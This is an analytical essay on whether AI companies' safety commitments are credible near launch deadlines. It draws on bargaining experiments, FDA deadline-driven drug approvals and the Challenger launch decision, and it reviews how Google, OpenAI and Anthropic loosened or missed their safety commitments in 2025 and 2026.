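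Johnson and colleagues then replaced the second player with a computer program and told participants that it would play the backward-induction strategy. Participants had no reason to be fair to a program or to fear an angry rejection, so if those motives alone explained the earlier average offer of $2.11, the average should have fallen to $1.25. It fell only to $1.84. After the experimenters taught participants how backward induction works, their average offer to the program was $1.22.

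The original offers were 86 cents above the prediction. Playing against a program removed 27 cents of this, or about a third, and the rest disappeared once people knew how to solve the game. At least in this experiment, failure to look ahead seems to have mattered more than fairness.

The experimenters also hid the amounts available in each round on a computer screen and recorded which amounts participants looked at. Someone using backward induction has to start with the last round, but participants did not look at the amounts in that order. Güth and Kocher note that participants made early offers before looking up the later amounts.

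Practice may not be enough to correct this. Güth and Kocher report that, in other experiments, having participants play the last round first, then the last two, and so on usually did not lead to backward induction. Direct instruction worked quickly, but even trained players had to allow for what others didn't know. When they bargained with untrained people, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11.

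This bears on why a company makes a promise it won't keep. The people who write its safety framework may just not have worked through the decision they will face if the safeguards are late, rather than being insincere or unusually brave. Holden Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's early requirements came about is consistent with this.

### Higher stakes and more skilled players

In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, Van Dolder and colleagues (2026) tested whether people look further ahead when they have more to gain. They went outside the laboratory and used 10,071 rounds of a game from the American television show *The Price Is Right*.

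Three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked from 5 to 100. After one spin, each can stop or add the result of a second spin. Whoever gets closest to 100 without going over reaches a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. The first contestant has to beat two others and should usually stop only with 70 or more. The second, if already ahead of the first, has only one person left to beat and can usually stop at 55 or 60.

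First contestants often stopped too early, as if they had to beat only the next person. Klein Teeselink and colleagues estimate that about 41% of contestants looked just one step ahead. This share fell from 65% in the earliest part of the data to 18% in the latest, so people seem to have learned from decades of watching the show. Second contestants' mistakes were more evenly divided between stopping too early and spinning too often. Only one contestant played after them, so looking one step ahead was enough.

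The game involves no bargaining, and the wheel gives players no reason to feel insulted, so it is a fairly clean test of foresight. The results support the idea that predictions about the last step or two are more reliable than predictions about a long chain of moves.

Skill also helps people reason backward. Levitt, List and Sadoff had chess players play a game in which two people take turns adding small numbers to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. Players can solve it by working back from 100, and many of the chess players did. But their success at this game was not systematically related to their choices in the centipede game, where backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once. People who can solve a game backward evidently don't necessarily trust an opponent to do the same.

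AI companies employ many people who could solve either game, and product leaders need to look only one step ahead to see whether a safety officer will give way in June. Poor foresight therefore does little to keep an empty threat credible close to the deadline, although it may explain why people took the threat seriously two years earlier.

### Bargaining against the clock

In the experiments described so far, players made offers in a fixed order. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988) studied bargaining in which people could exchange proposals freely until time ran out. A large number of agreements came in the final seconds. Changing the experimental conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

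The standard alternating-offer models instead predict that rational players agree immediately. Late agreement fits the theories of stubborn bargainers better, but it also fits other theories. Gneezy and colleagues, in *Bargaining under a Deadline*, mention one in which a bargainer in a strong position waits to prove its strength. In another, by Fershtman and Seidmann, a player who has refused an offer is committed to refusing anything worse, so both players delay until the deadline.

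A safety officer may be in that position. If she has rejected one launch plan in writing, she will find it hard to approve a weaker one, so the product leaders might save their most serious proposal for the last week.

Gneezy and colleagues warn that late agreements can have several causes, because players have many strategic reasons to delay but can express them only through timing. When an AI company settles its safeguards the night before a launch, it may have given in on safety, or its product leaders may have given way.

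### What people learn from playing again

Experienced responders don't seem to refuse poor last offers less often than beginners do, which suggests that refusing is not just a beginner's mistake. Güth and Kocher cite a meta-study by Cooper and Dutcher in which responders became less willing to accept low offers as they gained experience. In an experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, people played 100 rounds with changing partners and quickly settled on equal division.

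Experience has a different effect in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players repeatedly decide whether to cooperate and both know which round is the last. Players earn more by defecting in the last round, so backward induction predicts that they will never cooperate. But real players cooperate until near the end.

Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2018) reanalysed earlier experiments on this game and ran a new one. They found that, as people played more of these repeated games, they came to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect. With further experience, the first defection came earlier, and play moved slowly toward the backward-induction outcome, one round at a time.

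The two results are easier to reconcile given what players learn in each game. In the ultimatum game, a proposer whose low offer is rejected gets nothing and learns to offer more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who keeps cooperating until the end loses to a partner who defects just before it, and learns to defect sooner.

If a safety officer at an AI company blocks the first inadequate launch, product leaders may learn to have the safeguards ready for the next one. If she lets it through, they may learn to start work on them even later. But cooperation unravelling in the repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on everyone knowing when the game will end, which is seldom true of a series of launches.

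### From student pairs to companies

Most of these experiments used individuals, but a company decides through committees. Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv (1998) compared individuals with three-person groups in the ultimatum game. Groups offered less and seemed willing to accept less. Oosterbeek and colleagues left experiments with group decisions out of their meta-analysis, so its refusal rate of 16.2% may be too high for a board of directors. But three students sharing the same winnings have little to disagree about, while a board can include an investor who wants to launch and a trustee who doesn't.

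Refusing a launch also destroys less than refusing an ultimatum. Ramzi Suleiman studied games in which both players keep a fixed fraction of their proposed shares after a refusal. If the fraction is 85%, a responder who refuses 20 out of 100 loses 3 and the proposer loses 12. Güth and Kocher report that a weaker veto like this can be enough to produce fair divisions. They add that the outcome can depend heavily on how the responder's loss compares with the proposer's, which is another reason to give the veto to someone with little to lose from a delay.

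A veto is weaker still if the proposer can offer the deal to someone else. In experiments where several responders compete, the one who will accept the least gets the deal, and the proposer keeps much more than half. A developer has a similar advantage over regulators if it can launch first in whichever country has the weakest requirements.

The largest difference between these experiments and an AI launch is that a launch can endanger people who take no part in the decision. Werner Güth and Eric van Damme (1998) came closest to this situation. In their experiment, a proposer divided money between themselves and two other people, one of whom could veto the division while the other had no say. Neither the proposer nor the person with the veto seemed to care much about the person with no say, although participants in a later experiment run through a newspaper showed some concern.

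If safety officers behaved this way, product leaders could win their approval by looking after them and neglecting everyone else. There is reason to expect better of safety officers, because the third person in the experiment stood to miss out on free money, and many people who wouldn't give up their own winnings to get a stranger a larger gift would give up a good deal to avoid injuring one. A company can also choose a safety officer because she cares about strangers, whereas the experimenters gave someone a veto without selecting for that.

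## Safety decisions made against deadlines in other fields

Drug regulators and space agencies make safety decisions against deadlines with far more at stake than the money in an ultimatum experiment. If a deadline makes people give way on safety, the decisions they make just before it should be worse than their other decisions. Some evidence suggests they are, but people also make worse decisions when they are merely in a hurry.

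### Drug approvals just before the deadline

In the two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency had to review nine out of ten applications on time. The limit was six months for drugs that promised a significant improvement and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*).

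The limits clearly affected the timing of the agency's drug approvals. Among the high-priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth. Before the limits, the sixth-month rate had been lower than the fourth-month rate. When Congress shortened the limit for other drugs from twelve months to ten, approvals began to bunch in the tenth month.

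In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 14% of these drugs left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five warnings, but replied that the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch".

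In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had a serious safety problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. These figures imply that the odds of a serious problem were about 3.4 times as high near the deadline (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 7.9). The original figures implied a ratio of about 5, so the correction reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The standard errors imply confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The withdrawal interval is wide because safety withdrawals are rare.

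Later studies disagree about whether drugs approved near the deadline have more safety problems. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no association between when in the review a drug was approved and later warnings or withdrawals. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 results, was a co-author. In the same year, Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs and found 1.9 times as many safety events among those approved near the deadline, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05, as reported in Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017). They also counted official safety communications, which are less drastic than a withdrawal. An effect probably exists, but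 it may well be smaller than first estimated.

### Hard cases and hurried work

Some of the effect could come from the drugs themselves, since reviewers can finish an easy case early, while a difficult one may take all the time available. Downing and colleagues found less than half as many safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), found that drugs with reviews longer than 400 days tended to need their first safety action sooner. But if difficulty explained the whole effect, drugs approved just after the deadline should do at least as badly as those approved just before it.

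The FDA's incentives look like those of a veto-holder at an AI company. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the agency is sure to be penalized quickly for missing a deadline, whereas the damage to its reputation from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Such an imbalance can make a veto an empty threat, because the veto-holder expects to lose more by waiting than by giving way.

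But the FDA can also meet its deadline by rejecting an application, since its target is only to reach a decision. Carpenter and colleagues note that a rejection before the deadline often just sends the work back to the company, with much less risk to the agency's reputation. The deadline therefore penalises further checking more than it does rejection.

Hurried work is a better explanation. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications and had to rush to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Labels tell doctors about doses and dangers, so mistakes in a rushed label can lead to harm even when the drug is good. The FDA also consulted its outside advisers less often after the deadlines began.

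The same thing could happen at an AI company even if its safety officer has a credible veto. If she has two weeks for tests that need six, she may approve a dangerous model because she hasn't found the problem that would have made her refuse.

### Deadlines without a penalty

Regulators also seem to hurry when they face no penalty for being late. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined 3,312 American drug applications and 4,871 approvals in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month.

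Holidays had a similar effect, but only where people celebrate them. Approvals rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, but not in other countries. In the week before Lunar New Year, approvals rose in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe. None of these dates was an official deadline, and the FDA's financial year ends in September.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The standard errors imply a confidence interval of about 6% to 32% for Europe, but the American interval extends to zero. Widely used drugs produce more reports, so Cohen and colleagues also adjusted for how widely Americans used each drug, and the pattern remained.

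They also tested other explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their riskiest applications for a December review. The problems were worse in years when an unusually large share of approvals came in December, which suggests that reviewers were rushing to finish reviews before the end of the year.

A regulator loses very little by leaving a file until January, yet standards seem to slip anyway. This makes it harder to use slipping standards as evidence of an empty threat. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators lean towards approval because people can count approvals immediately but cannot see the harm that a rejection prevents.

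Hurried approvals may benefit the public on balance if a regulator is usually too cautious, but that is no reason to be less cautious only in December. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which regulators would look again at year-end approvals in early January before any of the drugs went on sale.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, crosswinds forced NASA to postpone the launch of the space shuttle Challenger until the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), which alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge, because cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap.

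The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. In a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. On that flight, hot gas had leaked past the first seal. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he couldn't recommend a launch either.

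George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior Thiokol manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend a launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

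### Was Thiokol's veto an empty threat?

Thiokol's managers had something close to a veto, since Hardy had told them he would not go against their advice. They withdrew their objection to launching within half an hour. The Commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". On this reading, refusing would have damaged Thiokol's relationship with NASA, while the crew, who had no part in the discussion, bore most of the danger of launching.

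But an accident would also be terrible for Thiokol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm to the company would be 10 from annoying NASA and 1,000 from an accident. Refusing to approve the launch would then be better if the cold raised the chance of an accident by more than 1 percentage point. Managers who thought it added only 0.1 points would approve the launch, and if they were wrong, it would be because they misjudged the rocket's risk.

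The managers' testimony supports this second reading. Mason recalled tests in which O-rings still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of them, and the managers expected a second O-ring to hold if the first one failed. Mason also said that Hardy's remark made little difference to him, though after seven deaths he had good reason to play down a customer's influence.

Lund gave a third explanation. Thiokol normally had to prove that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the rocket would fail, and they couldn't. This switch in the burden of proof matters whenever the evidence is incomplete, because doubt is a reason to wait if people must prove that a launch is safe, but lets the launch go ahead if they must prove that it is dangerous. Tests of AI models often leave similar doubt about whether a model has crossed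 a capability threshold.

That afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or later the next day. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, took the 53°F limit as a new rule for every launch and worried that it could ground the shuttle until April. An AI safety officer who asks for one more week may meet similar resistance if product leaders think every later model will have to wait too.

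### Deviations that people stopped noticing

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book whose conclusions Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. In what she called the normalisation of deviance, people notice a departure from what the design should do, decide that it is tolerable, and see the next flight return safely. They come to see the departure as normal, and a slightly larger one then seems tolerable too. This can happen without anyone making a cynical calculation or knowingly breaking a rule.

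The Commission on the Challenger accident found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with the O-ring joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. In July 1985, after finding damage to a backup seal, Mulloy placed a formal restriction on later launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. His project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system for tracking anomalies. Kilminster and Mulloy certified the boosters for Challenger's last flight nearly two weeks before the launch, in papers that did not mention the O-rings.

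Standards had therefore slipped long before the final evening. An empty veto could also explain the six waivers, if Mulloy thought the seals were dangerous but minded a delay more. The two explanations differ over what he and his colleagues believed, which is hard to establish afterwards. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That wording covers both the strategic reading, in which managers knew of the danger, and Vaughan's, in which they only should have known.

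The two accounts can also be combined. Each safe flight lowers people's estimate of the danger, so a smaller loss from delay is enough to make them give way. At an AI company, several launches with unfinished safeguards and no visible harm could have the same effect. Heavier penalties would do little to prevent this if staff no longer saw the missing safeguards as a breach. A reviewer who had not been present for the earlier launches might help more.

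Vaughan's account is less convincing about the engineers, who had also watched the shuttle return safely many times but still objected to a launch in the cold. It does not explain why their managers first backed them and then changed sides half an hour later, after an angry response from NASA.

Someone with the power to veto a launch can't act on a warning she never hears, however much she would lose from an accident. The Commission's chairman asked four senior officials who might have stopped the launch, including the launch director, Gene Thomas, whether they had known about Thiokol's objection, and all four said they had not. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known, though he said this with hindsight. The Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference.

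### The refusals missing from the record

People study the Challenger launch because it ended in disaster. If Thiokol's managers had kept to their recommendation against launching, the shuttle would have flown on a warmer day and few people would remember the argument. Hardy testified that the discussion was not unusual for a question about flight readiness. We cannot learn from one accident how often such objections succeeded.

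The drug studies avoid part of this problem because they include drugs that turned out to be safe. But they leave out rejected drugs, for which the FDA does not consistently publish data. Cohen and colleagues could not see when regulators rejected applications either. So neither study can show how often regulators refused approval as a deadline approached, which is the most useful thing to know about a veto.

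Less than a day before Challenger launched, NASA had called off an attempt because of crosswinds, despite much the same pressure to fly. On the last night, officials also learned that the weather in the booster recovery area was outside the official limits, but those limits were only advisory, and they went ahead. There was no official limit for the temperature of the joints, and Mulloy complained that Thiokol was trying to create one on the eve of a launch. The crosswind decision was easier partly because waiting for the wind to drop delayed the launch by only a day, but also because anyone could measure the wind, which left much less to argue about.

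## Commitments loosened or missed before launches

In the spring of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched an important model within weeks of missing or loosening a safety commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic went much further and dropped its promise to pause. If last-round pressure explains these cases, we would expect the companies to have loosened the commitments that were about to delay a model and kept the others.

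### Google's late model card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model so far. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, limits and risks. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google had promised this kind of information three times: at the White House in July 2023, in a G7 code of conduct that October, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The White House promise covered every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

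A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had not appeared a week later. Google published a first version later that month, which critics found short on detail. The company did not mention rivals, but Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology both blamed the rush to be first.

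If Google had finished its tests, launching without the model card added little danger, so the decision depended almost entirely on how much Google would lose by breaking its promise. In the launch example, the veto-holder loses half a unit for each day of delay. She would lose 7 units by waiting two weeks for a model card, so she would hold the launch only if she would lose at least that much by breaking the promise. Google seems to have suffered little more than critical press coverage.

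The promises that Nolan and Kahn quote also set no date. A company that promises a report without a date can always describe a missing one as late, so it never has to either publish or admit to breaking its word. Earlier that year, OpenAI had similarly published the safety report for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool's first release.

### OpenAI's shorter tests and its clause about rivals

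In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI credited more efficient methods, including automated tests. OpenAI's framework set no minimum testing time, so the cut did not clearly break a commitment. But it could have much the same effect as loosening a commitment, because a safety officer can only object to problems that someone has found.

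On 15 April OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company would no longer test models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and watch for violations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

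OpenAI also added a clause saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met these conditions.

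Goldman and Kahn also report that OpenAI, which had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. This change may be smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before the company adds any.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 within about a day of publishing the new framework, and released o3, a stronger model, on 16 April, the day after the framework came out. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. A company can avoid breaking a promise about frontier models by deciding that its latest model isn't one, much as it can avoid a required safeguard by deciding that a model is below the capability threshold.

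Miranda Bogen, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that companies might drop a risk from their frameworks just as their models approached it. Under the old rules, a high enough score for persuasion could have blocked a launch. But an independent safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that dropping the category was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and the harm is vaguer than that of a chemical or biological attack. Outsiders don't know how close OpenAI's next models were to the old limit, so they can't tell whether the company dropped the category because it might have blocked a launch or because the test was bad.

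The rival clause is easier to interpret because its trigger is explicit. It reduces in advance what OpenAI would lose by loosening its safeguards in one situation, since OpenAI could follow a less careful competitor without breaking its word. OpenAI would still have to keep its safeguards until a competitor went first, but the clause is weak because a single competitor is enough to trigger it.

### Anthropic's security standard and Claude Opus 4

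Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 is mainly for models that could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons. One part is meant to stop users from getting this help, and another to stop thieves from stealing the model's weights. Under the policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could normally release a model past the relevant threshold only after putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checking that the model did not need stronger ones.

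On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security part of its ASL-3 standard. Until then, the only employees and other insiders explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with ASL-3 safeguards.

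Anthropic gives its explanation in the list of changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It argues that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. Anthropic did not mention competitors.

This argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable six months earlier, so it does not explain the timing. Karnofsky's later account suggests a reason for the timing. He writes that some people at Anthropic thought the standard required protection even against technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic for the time available. Other staff had always thought the standard demanded less. Depending on which reading was right, Anthropic either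 changed a rule it could not have met by the launch date or clarified one it already met.

Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model was past the threshold. It could more easily have argued that the model fell short. The case resembles the launch example with a breach cost of 12, where the veto-holder's threat is credible but she still accepts partial safeguards. Anthropic had most of the promised protection ready and removed from the standard a part that may not have been ready.

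Anthropic had already dropped a related promise. In its first policy, from 2023, it said it would define ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. On 31 March 2025, 52 days before launching Opus 4, it removed a commitment to prepare the tests for each new level in advance, explaining that capability thresholds do not come in neatly grouped levels. At the launch, a journalist asked about the original promise, and a spokesperson called that policy outdated.

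### The promise to pause

Anthropic's central promise in its first policy was that if its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until it could comply with its own safety procedures. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently had not read the policy. Hubinger also thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause one day.

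Anthropic's policy always contained an exception, which the company widened in October 2024. According to GovAI, the first version's exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The wider exception applied if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements because doing so would add little to the danger, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

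Even the wider exception applied only if a competitor was going ahead. Mowshowitz emphasizes this condition because, under the new policy, Anthropic is willing to reach a dangerous threshold first.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
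|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
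| Sabotage the work of organisations that rely on it | Describe its abilities, monitoring and risks in public reports | Make a strong argument that it won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment and get outside review | Make a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious staff and the model's own goals |

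For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation, but in the second and fourth rows it promises much less than it recommends. The stronger security in the second row is roughly Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by states. Anthropic's previous policy committed it to this security, but now it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

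It still promises to delay a model in two situations, but only if the model is "highly capable", the kind in the last row. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any single competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model for this.

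A race is most dangerous when two companies are evenly matched and neither has adequate safeguards. Suppose Anthropic and one competitor are in that position, each with a highly capable model. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to wait unless it judged that the competitor was about to go ahead. Version 3.0 does not commit Anthropic to waiting in this case, because Anthropic has no clear lead and the competitor lacks strong safeguards.

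Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, which put them at a disadvantage. The new policy similarly requires evidence before Anthropic must delay, so uncertainty about competitors favours going ahead.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports in place of the old requirements. The Roadmap sets out safety goals that the company calls "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic will report whether it meets these goals and will try not to weaken one merely because it failed to achieve it, but they are not hard commitments. Every three to six months, a Risk Report gives Anthropic's overall assessment of the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally.

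Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). It added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and changed its definition of a highly capable model. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In version 3.1, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees or expects progress at double the rate it would have had without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

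Anthropic described these changes as mostly clarifications. Five days later, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. It isn't clear from the wording whether the new definition is easier or harder to meet, so the timing alone is poor evidence that Anthropic made the changes to ease the launch. The sentence about pausing is also hard to rely on, because no outsider could show that Anthropic had failed to consider something strongly.

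### The case for dropping it

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blames a combination of three problems: the old requirements at higher levels were very hard for one company to meet, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the thresholds were much more ambiguous than Anthropic had expected.

Anthropic gives biology as an example of ambiguous evidence. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A company that pauses on this kind of evidence will struggle to persuade governments or competitors to pause too.

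The requirements were hard to meet partly for technical reasons. Anthropic cites RAND, which judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

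The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky does not see the race to powerful AI as mainly a coordination problem. He thinks some companies close to the leaders would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. A voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted safety frameworks to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He thinks a pause on ambiguous evidence would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

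He also objects that the old rule pressured Anthropic to find that its models had not crossed a threshold. GovAI adds that this pressure could mislead the public about the risk.

The heavier the promised penalty for crossing a threshold, the more reason an assessor has to slant the findings. She has little reason to do so if crossing it only adds a paragraph to a report, but a strong reason if it means a year without new models. Removing the penalty, however, also removes much of the reason for having a threshold. An alternative is to keep the penalty and let someone with no stake in the launch decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic requires outside review of some Risk Reports, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate.

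### When the maker can rewrite the promise

Many critics took the change as proof that Anthropic had never made a commitment. A promise to pause under stated conditions is worth little if the company can change the conditions once they become inconvenient. Any pause would then depend most on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea when the time came, a condition the policy left out. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to replace "committed" with "intending" when it describes its new policy.

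Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't keep its promise, and that admitting this early was much better than quietly changing the policy before a release. Oliver Habryka called the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it. Both still want people to hold Anthropic accountable for having made the promise.

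Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is dishonourable, because otherwise companies will be afraid to admit mistakes. In the terms of the veto condition, he is asking outsiders to lower the breach cost. That would make it easier to correct bad promises, but also easier to loosen good ones that had become burdensome. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was supposed to be what enforced the commitments.

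The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Drake Thomas of Anthropic accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the claim about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such commitments worked, which would make them easier to turn into law.

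Thomas also conceded that the company's early statements had presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than version 3.0 does, and that this showed poor judgement. He said that staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy from January 2025. So for over a year, people inside Anthropic had reason to doubt the promise to pause while outsiders could still read it on the company's website. This doesn't show that anyone set out to deceive outsiders, since the early discussion was preliminary and the board approved the change only shortly before its release.

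Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on public reporting, but he worried that without a clear point at which development must stop, the danger could grow gradually without ever prompting alarm. Diane Vaughan's account of the space shuttle describes a similar drift, in which each safe flight made a slightly larger problem seem normal.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the analysis for GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but the company believed it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise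 and explain why.

They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. While the promise stood, launching without adequate safeguards would have attracted more scrutiny and possibly intervention by regulators. A pause would also have been a convincing warning to everyone else. A report that the risk is unacceptable but the launch is justified is unlikely to get the same reaction.

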